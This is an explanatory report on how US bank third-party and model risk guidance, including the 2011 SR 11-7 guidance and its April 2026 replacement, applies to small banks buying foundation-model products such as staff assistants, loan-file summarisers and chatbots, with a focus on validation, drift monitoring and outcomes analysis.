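# Bank third-party and model risk guidance applied to foundation model vendors

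## Small banks, supervisory guidance and purchased AI models

Banks and credit unions in the United States buy AI models under two bodies of supervisory guidance, in which bank supervisors describe practices they consider sound. Third-party risk management guidance covers how a bank should choose a supplier, what the contract should contain and how to monitor the supplier afterwards. Model risk guidance covers harm from models that are wrong or that staff misuse. Supervisors wrote the first for outsourced services such as payment processing, and the second for statistical models such as credit scores. Small institutions are now buying general-purpose AI models, which fit neither description well, either directly from companies such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI or as part of another company's software.

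In April 2026, the federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 model risk guidance with a version that excludes generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. In September, they proposed a replacement for their 2023 third-party guidance, which remains in effect until they finalize the new version. A small bank that signs a contract for a generative AI product in December 2026 therefore has third-party guidance that may soon change and no interagency model risk guidance that covers the product.

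### What a foundation model is, to a buyer

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks its maker did not specify. The ones small banks buy mostly produce text. The model takes a passage and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software then picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats this until the answer is complete. These models differ in three ways from the software and scoring models small banks are used to buying.

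A credit-scoring model does one job, and a bank can check whether it does that job well. An employee with a subscription to a foundation model can use it to draft a marketing letter one day and summarise a borrower's tax return the next, without a new installation or contract. This makes due diligence, the checks a bank makes before signing, hard to focus, because the product's use depends on what staff type and the bank has no fixed job to test it against.

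A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can produce two differently worded answers and occasionally two that differ in substance. A small change in the wording of the question can have the same effect. Customers can often reduce the randomness, but this makes answers more consistent without correcting wrong ones. A bank can learn a good deal about a scorecard from a handful of correct results, because the scorecard returns the same number for the same applicant every time, but it learns much less about a language model from a handful of correct summaries. The model's errors are also hard to spot because an invented loan term reads as smoothly as a real one.

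Vendors change their models after banks have tested them. The model runs on computers that the vendor owns or rents, and the vendor can retrain it, adjust its safety filters, rewrite the standing instructions that shape its answers, or retire it. Some vendors let customers stay on a dated version for a while, but a bank that gets the model through another firm's software usually cannot choose to do this. Tests that a bank ran in March may therefore not apply to the model available in September.

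### How many small institutions use AI, and with what staff

Adoption has been quick, though the figures depend on who was asked and what they were asked. Cornerstone Advisors, a consultancy, surveyed 416 executives for a report released in January 2026. According to CU Times's *CU Leaders Remain Optimistic Despite Unmet Economic Expectations* (2026), 49% of banks had deployed generative AI, up from 16% a year earlier, and 59% of credit unions had, up from 36%. Credit unions were also ahead on chatbots (46% had invested in or deployed them, against 26% of banks) and on AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending messages or starting transactions (17% against 7%). Most of these executives worked at institutions with between $250 million and $50 billion in assets, so the sample includes institutions much larger than a small local bank.

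The *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026), from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the umbrella group of the state agencies, covers banks closer to that kind. About 53% of respondents were piloting AI of any kind or using it in a limited way in particular functions. Wolf & Company's *Survey Results* (2026) reports that every institution in its sample used AI, with 30% confined to ad hoc use or to features that a vendor had built into other products. Wolf & Company sells AI advice to banks, so its finding of universal use deserves some discount, but the 30% figure suggests that a sizeable minority of institutions get AI as a feature of another product.

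Bankers have mostly kept generative AI away from customers. A survey by the American Bankers Association, a trade group, found that banks favour using it for document review, policy analysis, compliance testing, research and internal communications (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA survey*, 2026). The same bankers warned that a bank which avoids AI will become more dependent on vendors and lose its own expertise. But a community bank that adopts AI also relies on vendors. Ni (2026), in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*, reported that community bank executives want regulatory standards to account for the added risk.

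In a survey of executives at 409 banks by IntraFi, a deposit-services firm, 87% said that staffing had held steady or grown over three years, according to Georgia CEO's *Bank Executives Cite Economy, Cybersecurity Risks as Top Concerns* (2026). In American Banker's *Exclusive research*, 61% of respondents from community banks and 60% from credit unions said informal knowledge sharing was a key way for employees to learn AI skills. Colleagues can teach one another to use an AI assistant this way, but testing one takes specialist knowledge that is harder to pick up.

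### An example bank and its three purchases

A hypothetical bank has $400 million in assets, 60 employees and no data scientist. Its size is ordinary. Roughly 69% of the 268 banks that answered the previous year's survey by CSBS (2025) had between $100 million and $1 billion in assets, though responding was voluntary. The hypothetical bank makes three purchases.

- (a) A staff assistant, by subscription from a model vendor, meaning a company that trains a foundation model and sells access to it. Employees type questions and paste in documents. The vendor is a third party, a company the bank deals with directly.
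- (b) A loan-file summariser. A small software firm built it on a vendor's model. It reads tax returns, financial statements and appraisals and writes a digest for the loan officer. The software firm is the third party, and the model vendor is a fourth party, a supplier to that firm.
- (c) A customer chatbot from the bank's core provider, the company that runs its central record-keeping and payment software. The provider added the chatbot to a product the bank already had, and the bank switched it on. The model vendor is again a fourth party, and the bank may not know which vendor it is.

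The bank has the most direct contact with the model vendor in purchase (a), where a mistake is likely to stay inside the bank, and the least in (c), where customers interact with the model.

### Who supervises the bank, and how an examination works

A bank's supervisor depends on its charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks and federal savings associations. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking agency and to a federal supervisor, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it has not. According to the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), state regulators supervise 79% of US banks. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises credit unions, which are owned by their members, and a state agency also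 supervises those with state charters. The example bank could hold a national or a state charter. The three federal banking agencies jointly issued both the third-party and the model risk guidance, so the guidance would apply to it either way. The NCUA did not join in issuing either one.

Supervisors learn about a bank mainly through examinations. Examiners request documents such as policies, board minutes, loan files and vendor contracts, then interview managers and test samples, on site or remotely. They finish with a written report and rate the bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, each from 1 (best) to 5. If they find a serious weakness, they can issue a matter requiring attention, a formal criticism that requires management to fix the problem. Examiners review technology separately, and in late November 2026 the ABA Banking Journal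 reported that the FDIC was seeking comments on changes to its information technology examinations.

Small banks see examiners less often than large ones. A small bank that is well managed and well capitalised can qualify for an on-site examination every 18 months instead of every 12. In September 2026 the agencies raised the asset limit for this schedule from $3 billion to $6 billion (Federal Reserve, *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks*, 2026). The example bank was already under the old limit. Examiners monitor such banks remotely between visits, but a vendor can replace the model behind a chatbot more than once in 18 months.

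The OCC (2025) also dropped the examination steps that its own policy, rather than statute, had required at community banks, including a fair-lending risk assessment in every supervisory cycle. Examiners may still do that work if they judge that a bank's risks call for it. A bank's use of a loan-file summariser could be a reason to do so, provided the examiner knows about it.

### What binds the bank

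Some agency guidelines bind banks as statutes and regulations do, although the name makes them sound optional. Section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act requires the banking agencies to set safety-and-soundness standards, and the agencies have issued many of these as "guidelines", which are distinct from guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Use of supervisory guidance* (2021) records that its rule on the limits of guidance includes a clause preserving the power of section 39 guidelines to create binding obligations.

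The safety-and-soundness standards cover internal controls and information systems, internal audit, loan documentation and credit underwriting, among other things. The OCC's *Safety and Soundness Standards* (2023) describes how the OCC enforces them at the banks it supervises. If the OCC finds that a bank has failed a standard, it may request a compliance plan, which the bank normally has 30 days to file. The OCC then has 30 days to approve the plan or ask for more information. If the bank doesn't file an acceptable plan, or materially fails to carry one out, the OCC must order it to correct the fault. The bank ordinarily gets notice and 14 days to respond before the OCC issues the order. After that, the OCC can go to a federal court or impose a civil money penalty. The procedure is the same whatever caused the failure. If the summariser in purchase (b) leaves a lien out of its digest and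 the loan officer never opens the file, the weakness is in the bank's underwriting, just as it would be if a junior employee had written the digest.

A second set of binding standards, under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, covers customer data. State banks in the Federal Reserve System must follow the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards*. Each bank must have a written information security program that its board or a board committee approves, and must adjust the program as technology and outsourcing arrangements change. The bank must also use appropriate due diligence in selecting service providers, require them by contract to put suitable safeguards in place, and, where its own risk assessment shows a need, monitor them, which includes reviewing audits or summaries of test results. A bank with 60 employees can do these things, and most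 banks of that size have long done them for their core provider.

It can be hard to tell whether a model vendor counts as a service provider. The Federal Reserve defines one as a company with access to customer information "through its provision of services directly to the bank". In purchase (a), the model vendor meets that definition if the bank lets employees paste customer records into the assistant. If the bank enforces a ban on this, the vendor probably falls outside the definition. In purchases (b) and (c), the model vendor may receive the same records, but it also falls outside the definition because it serves the software firm or the core provider. The bank must still protect information that others hold on its behalf. It does this through its contract with the software firm or core provider, and has to rely on that company to bind the model vendor in turn.

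These standards also cover only security. A chatbot that misquotes an overdraft fee to every caller does not put the bank in breach of them if it keeps every record confidential and intact.

Credit unions have a parallel set of information security guidelines. In *Guidance on Response Programs for Unauthorized Access to Member Information* (2025) and a companion notice from the same day, the NCUA proposed removing these guidelines from the federal regulations and reissuing them as letters to credit unions. It argued that keeping them in the regulations could give the false impression that they are binding. The statutory duty to safeguard members' information would remain.

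The remaining binding rules are consumer and fair-lending laws, under which a model's accuracy does matter. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending and entitles a rejected applicant to the reasons. Other statutes prohibit deceptive statements to customers, and the misquoted overdraft fee falls under these. A bank keeps these duties when it outsources the work. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* states that a bank's responsibility is the same as if it had performed the activity in-house.

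### What guidance can do

Supervisory guidance lacks the force of law, as five agencies, including the NCUA, affirmed in a joint statement in 2018. The FDIC later turned that statement into a rule, as its *Role of Supervisory Guidance* describes, and the other agencies that supervise small institutions did the same. Under the OCC's *Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance*, examiners will not issue a matter requiring attention for "non-compliance" with guidance, but they may cite it as an example of safe conduct. The NCUA's *Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance* makes matching commitments to credit unions.

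Guidance still has an indirect effect, because examiners need some measure of what prudent banks do. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule that narrows the grounds for a matter requiring attention. It took effect on November 2, according to the law firm Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Unless a bank has broken a banking law, examiners must now show that its practice departs from "generally accepted standards of prudent operation". Published guidance is an obvious place to look for those standards. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that examiners must also show that the practice has materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them or to threaten the deposit insurance fund. A staff assistant that occasionally misstates a policy will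 seldom come close to causing such harm. For most small AI purchases, then, the third-party guidance serves as advice from an experienced supervisor, and a bank that ignores it faces more risk from its customers and its own losses than from its examiner.

### The guidance documents in December 2026

The federal dates from April 2026 onwards come from the OCC's list of 2026 bulletins and its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The entry on the states is based on Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

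- April 4, 2011: model risk guidance, known as SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve. The agencies rescinded it on April 17, 2026.
- June 2023: interagency third-party guidance. It stands until the agencies complete a replacement.
- April 17, 2026: revised model risk guidance. It is current, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents.
- September 11, 2026: proposed replacement for the third-party guidance. It is open for comment until December 16, after an extension that the OCC announced on November 13.
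- September 11, 2026: interagency statement on the supervision of certain services that core providers supply to community banks. It is current.
- September 2026: AI examination material from CSBS for state examiners. It is current, and its use is optional.
- September 21, 2026: the OCC's work program for cybersecurity examinations. It is current.
- November 4, 2026: the OCC's supervisory framework for "super intelligence", the agency's new term for what it used to call artificial intelligence, which implies no particular level of ability. It is current.

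## The 2011 model risk guidance applied to a purchased language model

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued their model risk guidance, usually called SR 11-7, in April 2011. The agencies rescinded it on April 17, 2026, and it no longer applies to any bank. It is still worth reading closely because the people who check models at banks learned how from it, and banks and vendors continue to use its terms.

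Data Science & Engineering Experts' *SR 26-2 / SR 11-7 AI Model Risk Gap Assessment Template* (2026) is a consultancy's worksheet that lists fifteen requirements for a bank's AI models. It wrongly treats the 2026 guidance as an extension of the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the older text outright, but a bank that fills in the worksheet will still be working largely from 2011 ideas. Vendors have had to respond to those ideas too. Proofpoint, a cybersecurity company, has a standing reply to banks that must validate vendor products under SR 11-7, *Banking Organizations and Validation of Vendor and Other Third-Party Products*, in which it says it builds no financial models. The OCC's November 2026 framework for examiners includes a component called "Model Risk Management Extensions," so supervisors have evidently not dropped the older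 approach either.

### Why the agencies wrote it, and for which banks

By 2011 banks were using models to underwrite loans, value securities, measure risk and set capital and reserves. They had also begun applying them to more complex products and company-wide risk, partly because of new capital rules. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) warned that banks could lose money by acting on models that were wrong or misused. Earlier OCC guidance, from 2000, had concentrated on validation, in which people independent of a model's developers and users check that it works for its intended use. The 2011 guidance also covered how banks build models, use them day to day, and govern them through board oversight, written policies, internal audit and an inventory of every model in use.

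The agencies wrote that a community bank with a few moderately complex models might take steps "significantly less involved" than those of a larger bank. In a footnote, they added that smaller banks relying on vendor models might not need technical developers on staff. Such a bank still had to choose models that suited its size and business, and make sure they were appropriate for the intended use.

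The FDIC adopted the guidance only in 2017, with its *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017). The agency did not expect the guidance to apply to banks with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Adopts Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017). The example bank, with $400 million in assets, would have fallen below that threshold if it were a state bank outside the Federal Reserve System. It would have had to apply a scaled-down form of the guidance to the same product if it had a national charter.

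### Whether a loan-file summary counts as a model's output

The agencies defined a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". A model has an input component, a processing component that produces the estimates, and a reporting component that turns them into useful business information. The inputs may be qualitative or based on expert judgment, as long as the output is quantitative.

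The loan-file summariser in purchase (b) meets most of this definition because it processes data with a very large statistical model. On a plain reading, though, a text summary falls outside the definition, because a sentence saying that the borrower owns two warehouses is not a quantitative estimate. The language model does compute a probability for each next word, but it seems strained to treat those probabilities as the estimates and the prose as a report of them. The loan officer never sees the probabilities, and they measure how likely a word is in its context rather than anything directly about the borrower.

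If the software firm then adds the borrower's debt-service ratio to the digest, the summariser could become a model, depending on where the figures come from. The ratio is the cash available to pay debts divided by the payments due, so $180,000 of cash and $150,000 of payments give a ratio of 1.2. The OCC's 2021 handbook for examiners, which the agency withdrew in 2026 along with the guidance, distinguished models from tools that apply fixed rules to get a definite result, such as a spreadsheet that adds up a column. If an employee types in both figures and ordinary code divides them, the calculation is a tool.

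If the language model extracts the figures from the tax returns and financial statements, the result is no longer certain, because the model has to identify which items count as cash flow and which payments are debts. If it misses $15,000 of equipment lease payments that the bank counts as debt, the digest shows a ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.09. The output is a number inferred statistically from qualitative documents, which fits the 2011 definition well even if ordinary code does the final division.

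So one added line brings the product under the guidance, while a digest that omits a lien without warning stays outside it, which is odd because the missing lien could cost the bank far more. The agencies partly anticipated this in a footnote, where they wrote that qualitative approaches outside the definition should also have a "rigorous control process", without describing one. The OCC went further in its handbook, acknowledging that AI outputs are not always quantitative and telling examiners that some AI may meet the definition. Whatever label a bank chose, its risk management was supposed to match the risk of the AI's task. A bank that followed this advice would have spent little time on the definition and more on how its loan officers used the digest.

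### Two sources of model risk, and who challenges the model

The Federal Reserve and OCC traced model risk to two main causes. A model may contain fundamental errors and give inaccurate results, or people may misuse a sound model, for example by applying it to products or markets it was not designed for. The summariser can fail either way. It might report last year's revenue as this year's, which is an error in the output. Or it might work as designed but omit the crop insurance from a farm loan summary, because the software firm built it for commercial property. A loan officer who relies on that summary is misusing the summariser, and may have no way of knowing it.

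According to the agencies, risk rises with a model's complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, the breadth of its use and the size of its potential impact. They also told banks to look at risk across all their models, since several might depend on the same data or methods. The example bank's staff assistant, summariser and chatbot come from three suppliers, but all three could run on the same vendor's foundation model, so a single fault could affect them all at once.

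To control these risks, banks were supposed to subject models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. These people need incentive, technical competence, and influence. In a bank with 60 employees, the chief credit officer may have influence over lenders and reason to worry about bad loans, but probably lacks the technical competence. The agencies allowed banks to hire outside experts, provided that someone inside could understand and evaluate the results. Neither the officer nor the consultant can make the vendor retrain its model, but the bank can restrict how it uses the model or stop using it. The agencies listed limits on use among the ways to manage model risk.

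### What the guidance expected of vendors and their customers

The passage on vendor models, about a page long, is the part of SR 11-7 most relevant to a small bank. The agencies recognised that outside models are harder to check because the vendor has the expertise and some components are proprietary. They still told banks to apply the same principles as for in-house models, with some changes to the process.

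The bank was to start with a proper process for selecting vendor models. It should then expect the following from the vendor:

- evidence from the model's development that explains its components, design and intended use, so that the bank can judge whether it suits the bank's products and risks;
- test results showing that the product works as expected;
- a clear account of the model's limitations and assumptions, and of where its use may cause problems;
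- continued monitoring and comparison of results with outcomes, which the vendor should disclose to its customers, and updates where needed;
- information about the data used to develop the model.

The bank was also expected to validate its own use of the product. If it could not see the code, it was to rely more on testing how the outputs moved when the inputs changed, and on comparing the outputs with those of another model or source. It had to record and justify any customisation, investigate whether data and assumptions supplied by the vendor were relevant to its own situation, and assess how well the development data represented its circumstances. Once the model was in use, the bank was to keep monitoring it and comparing its outputs with the bank's own outcomes.

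The agencies wanted the bank to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible in case the vendor withdrew the product, went out of business or ended the contract. They also wanted contingency plans for when a model was no longer available or the vendor could no longer support it. For the summariser, the plan could be as simple as keeping loan officers in practice at reading files themselves. A bank whose newer officers have only worked from summaries would have more trouble coping without the model.

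Foundation model vendors supply some of this evidence in system cards, which report a model's abilities, general test results and known limitations. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what these companies disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models after release. They usually published test results, but often gave little detail on their methods or on whether the test questions had been in the training data. If the questions had been, a high score may reflect memorization more than ability.

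The test results are also poorly suited to this purpose, since a model vendor's score on graduate-level science questions is weak evidence of whether the summariser will notice a second mortgage in an appraisal. The bank should ask the software firm to test for that, which it could do, but the firm cannot hand over information about training data that the model vendor never gave it.

### Conceptual soundness

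The agencies divided validation into three parts: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. Checking conceptual soundness means judging whether a model's design, data and assumptions suit its purpose, mostly by reading the developer's documentation and running further tests.

Suppose a credit-scoring model predicts whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind within two years. Because the target is fixed, a validator can ask why each input should help to predict it. Past missed payments are an obvious candidate, but the day of the week someone applied would need explaining. The validator can also ask whether the people in the development data resemble the bank's own applicants. In a sensitivity test, the validator changes one input slightly and checks how the score changes. A small rise in a borrower's debts should make the score slightly worse, and a sudden jump suggests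 the model is unstable.

The documentation review mostly doesn't work for a foundation model. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), who work at Wells Fargo but write in their own name, set out to apply SR 11-7 to generative AI in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*. They conceded that it is "virtually impossible" to test the quality of such a model's training data, and proposed checks on what the bank can see. The bank would review published research on the model, explain why it chose that model, and examine the written instructions and settings that adapt it to the task. It would also try a simpler method and ask whether the generative model is worth its extra complexity. For purchase (b), the simpler method might be software that copies key sentences from the file, which can still miss important ones but is much less likely to invent a loan term.

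They offered less on how to explain the model's answers. Existing techniques estimate how much each input contributed to an output, but they require a lot of computing and often work word by word, which is a poor way to explain a paragraph. Tracing each fact in a summary back to its source is more promising. They wrote that explaining the model's behaviour in general may require a new idea of what an explanation is. For credit decisions, the OCC had wanted a thorough understanding of how a model reached its conclusions, so a bank that used the summariser to recommend approvals would have struggled to meet that expectation.

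Sensitivity testing carries over better, because it needs only the model's answers. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, tried it on a lending task in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026). Their prompt gave the classification rules and described a borrower with an income of €60,000, annual debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. Debt payments between 30% and 50% of income counted as medium risk, and this borrower's were 40%, so the right answer was "medium". They asked for the classification in five ways, 100 times each, at three settings of the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is.

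The answers depended strongly on the wording of the question. When the model was wrong, it called the borrower high risk. Asking it to review the debt ratio before answering did not fix the problem, and some alternative wordings made it worse. With one wording, the model sometimes began with "high risk", worked through the arithmetic and corrected itself a few lines later. The score for that wording rose to 100% if the researchers counted the whole response, but a loan officer who read only the first line would see the uncorrected answer.

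This model is unstable by the standard of the 2011 guidance, since a trivial change to the input altered the result. However, the test used a small, cheap Google model at fairly high temperatures, and a stronger model would probably do such simple arithmetic correctly. The test method will remain useful for longer than this result, and a bank can use it without seeing the model's inner workings.

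In their other experiment, on music recommendations, the researchers got varied answers when they gave background information in a separate message, but uniform answers when they put the same information in the question itself or in an uploaded file. A bank that tests a summariser by pasting loan documents into a chat window may therefore learn little about a product that uploads them as files.

### Ongoing monitoring

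Monitoring is supposed to confirm that a model still works after the bank puts it into use, and that nobody has altered it without permission. The agencies asked banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes. They also wanted only approved people to be able to change the code, and every change to be recorded. For a credit-scoring model, the bank can also check that applicants still resemble the people in the development data, compare the model's scores with a credit bureau's, and count how often loan officers override the result. A high override rate is often a sign that the model needs revision.

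Counting overrides works for the summariser too. If loan officers correct the digests and someone records the corrections, the bank will have useful evidence of where the product goes wrong. Controlling the code is harder, because the model vendor decides when its model changes. Faults can also appear when nobody intended a change, in which case the bank would have no change notice to act on. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites Anthropic's September 2025 report that a software fault had caused its Claude models to produce random anomalies under particular conditions on its computers.

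A bank can look for such changes by putting the same questions to the model at intervals. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest recording how often each answer appears and comparing the two sets of frequencies. One of their measures, total variation distance, adds up the differences between the old and new frequencies, ignoring their signs, and halves the total:

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of runs that gave answer i in the first test, and qᵢ is its share in the second. If the model rated a borrower medium risk in 95 of 100 runs and high risk in 5 in March, and the counts were 80 and 20 in September, the distance is half the sum of 0.15 and 0.15, or 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the model's behaviour has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the new answers are worse.

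Any such test can miss rare errors. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino increased the number of runs in one of their music experiments from 50 to 300, the number of distinct answers they saw rose from 7 to 11. An error that occurs once in a hundred runs has about a 60% chance of not appearing in 50 runs, and about a 5% chance of not appearing in 300. A scorecard doesn't have this problem because it always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

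Randomness also makes it difficult to reconstruct a past result. Setting the temperature to zero should make a model always choose the most probable word. Khatchadourian and Franco tested this by having five models answer questions from company filings, write client summaries and write database queries. They ran each condition 16 times, for a total of 480 runs. At zero temperature, two small models gave identical output every time, while GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did so only 12.5% of the time. Part of the explanation is that providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change the calculation. Khatchadourian and Franco cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a large model at zero temperature gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests.

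Khatchadourian and Franco go too far in concluding that the smallest models are suitable for all regulated tasks and that the largest one is not compliant. Their strictest measure counted two summaries as different if a single character differed, but SR 11-7 does not require word-for-word repetition. A small model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Both authors work for IBM, which makes one of the two small models that scored 100%. Their results still give a bank good reason to keep a copy of every digest that a loan officer uses, because the bank may not be able to reproduce it for an examiner.

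### Outcomes analysis

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. Credit scoring is close to an ideal case because the outcome being predicted is clear, since borrowers either repay or they don't. If a model gives each of 500 borrowers a 4% chance of default, the bank should expect about 20 defaults. If defaults are independent, the number would usually fall between about 11 and 29, so 45 defaults would mean the model has probably underestimated the risk. A small bank may have to wait years to collect enough defaults for a firm conclusion, and the agencies suggested early-warning measures for the meantime.

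No later event shows that a summary of a loan file was right. Repayment doesn't show it, because a borrower can repay even though the summary left out a lien, or default even though the summary was flawless. Experienced lenders might also disagree about which of two accurate summaries is better, for example when one leads with falling revenue and the other with strong collateral.

Parts of a summary do have right answers, however. A reviewer can check whether the revenue figure matches the tax return and whether the digest includes the lien. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore proposed scoring summaries separately on whether they cover all the key points, misstate facts and read well. They also described several ways to automate the search for false statements, because having people score every summary on every point can be "prohibitively expensive" even for a very large bank.

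One method uses a language model trained to judge whether one passage contradicts another. It compares each piece of the summary with the source document and flags conflicts. Another generates several summaries of the same file and looks for facts that differ between them, on the theory that a model is less consistent about things it has made up. This method would miss an error that the model repeats each time, such as misreading the same table in the same way. A third uses a model to turn the key facts in a summary into questions, answer them independently and check whether the answers match. All of these methods can make mistakes, and the proposal is to have people review a sample to measure how often they do. If a bank uses one AI model to grade another, the grading model also needs checking.

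The OCC told its examiners that back-testing, the usual comparison of forecasts with results, may be impossible for many models that detect money laundering, because nobody knows how much suspicious activity took place. Banks instead review a sample of the transactions the model flagged, to see how many were false alarms, and a sample of those it passed over, to see what it missed. A bank could follow this precedent with a summariser by checking whether the file supports the statements in the summary, and whether important facts in the file appear in the summary. The second check takes longer, since someone has to read the file first, but it is the one that would catch the missing lien.

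### Whether the principles carry over

Supervisors long maintained that the guidance was general enough to cover AI. In interviews for the 2025 report *Artificial Intelligence*, officials from the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the OCC told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that model risk guidance was relevant to AI, depending on the circumstances. Representatives of industry groups and financial institutions broadly agreed that existing guidance applies, although several wanted more clarity on how it applies to technologies with different levels of risk and how far a bank must be able to explain an AI's results. OCC examiners were already using their existing tools to find faults involving AI, and the agency had issued 17 matters requiring attention over AI since fiscal year 2020.

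Some commentators have held this position since the rescission. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must face the risks of generative AI even without definitive guidance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also think risk management principles still apply, but they accept that nobody can test every way of phrasing a task, so they recommend controls and continued testing while the model is in use.

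Other writers doubt that validation in the 2011 sense is possible. *Responsible Innovation* (2025), a paper on the use of language models in finance, argues that traditional model risk practices often work poorly for models bought from third parties, because buyers can see little of their workings or training data. Google, which sells such models, excluded generative AI and foundation models from its paper on applying the existing guidance to machine learning. Khatchadourian and Franco chose open models for their experiments so that they could inspect how the software selects its words, which they considered critical to proving their claims. A bank that subscribes to a closed model cannot inspect this. The agencies left generative AI out of the 2026 guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*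 (2026).

Banks have used credit bureau scores for decades without seeing the full formula, so secrecy alone doesn't settle the argument. They could use the scores safely because each one is a definite prediction, which a bank can check against defaults among its own borrowers. Strong outcomes analysis made up for weak evidence about the design. A summariser's design is also hidden, but its outcomes are hard to measure, so the bank has much less evidence to rely on. This seems to be the best argument against the view that the principles simply carry over, and it would be much weaker if someone developed a reliable and inexpensive way to score summaries.

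The agencies allowed for models that a bank could not fully validate, but said the bank should record the gap, tell users and senior managers about it, and reduce the risk by other means. Bhattacharyya and colleagues rely heavily on such measures, including trained reviewers who check outputs before anyone acts on them. For the example bank, the natural measure is to have the loan officer check the summary against the original file. Rereading every document would take up most of the time the summariser saves. Checking only the liens, income figures and debts would keep most of the benefit and cover the errors most likely to cause a loss.

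A bank could defend that as a reasonable application of SR 11-7 to purchase (b), because the software firm has restricted a general-purpose model to one task, and the bank can say what a good result looks like. Purchase (a), the staff assistant, is harder because the agencies wanted validation to test a model against its "design objectives and business uses", and employees can use the assistant for anything they think of. The bank would have to approve a short list of tasks and check each one separately. The chatbot in purchase (c) falls between the two. Customers can ask it anything, but many of their questions, such as the size of the overdraft fee, have one right answer.

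## The April 2026 replacement and its exclusion of generative AI

The OCC began relaxing its model risk guidance for small banks six months before the agencies replaced it. In Bulletin 2025-26, issued in October 2025, it told community banks (here meaning those with up to $30 billion in assets) that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year. The 2011 text had described full validation "at some fixed interval" as generally good practice, and some readers took the interval to be a year. It also called for a yearly review of each model, which probably added to the confusion, although that review could just confirm that the earlier validation was still good enough.

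According to the OCC, even small banks with simple operations had been running full validations every year, or had set up in-house modelling teams in case a vendor's model failed. The OCC promised not to criticise a bank solely for how often or how thoroughly it validated, provided the bank had reasonably matched the work to its risks. A national bank could therefore have tested a loan-file summariser before buying it and again when the software firm changed the underlying model, without also validating it every year. The bulletin covered only banks the OCC supervises, so the promise did not extend to state banks.

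### What the agencies withdrew

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued guidance known as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. It replaced SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on the models banks use to detect money laundering. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models. The FDIC rescinded its 2017 letter adopting the older guidance and its own copy of the money-laundering statement, according to Independent Banker's *Agencies issue revised model risk management guidance*. The OCC did not list Bulletin 2025-26 among its rescissions and cited it in a footnote, so that bulletin's assurance about annual validation appears to stand.

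The new text is much less detailed than the old one. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a comparison by the consultancy Patomak, lists the deletions, including the annual review, the term "model owner", explicit duties for the board, and long passages on how to develop, validate and monitor models. The agencies kept effective challenge and the division of validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

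Some of the changes suit a small bank. The agencies wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk department. They also accepted that a bank may sometimes need to use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then tell users about the model's limitations and either restrict its use or monitor it more closely. A bank can treat a model as immaterial if its purpose is minor and little depends on its output. It may then only need to keep the model on a list and check whether people start relying on it more.

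### Which models and which banks the guidance covers

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies kept the core of the 2011 definition, so a model's output must still be a quantitative estimate. But a method must now be "complex" to count as a model, and the list of theories it may apply no longer includes mathematical ones. The agencies also explicitly excluded simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software not based on any of the listed theories, much as the OCC's old handbook had. They narrowed model risk to "adverse financial consequences", while the 2011 text had also included damage to a bank's reputation.

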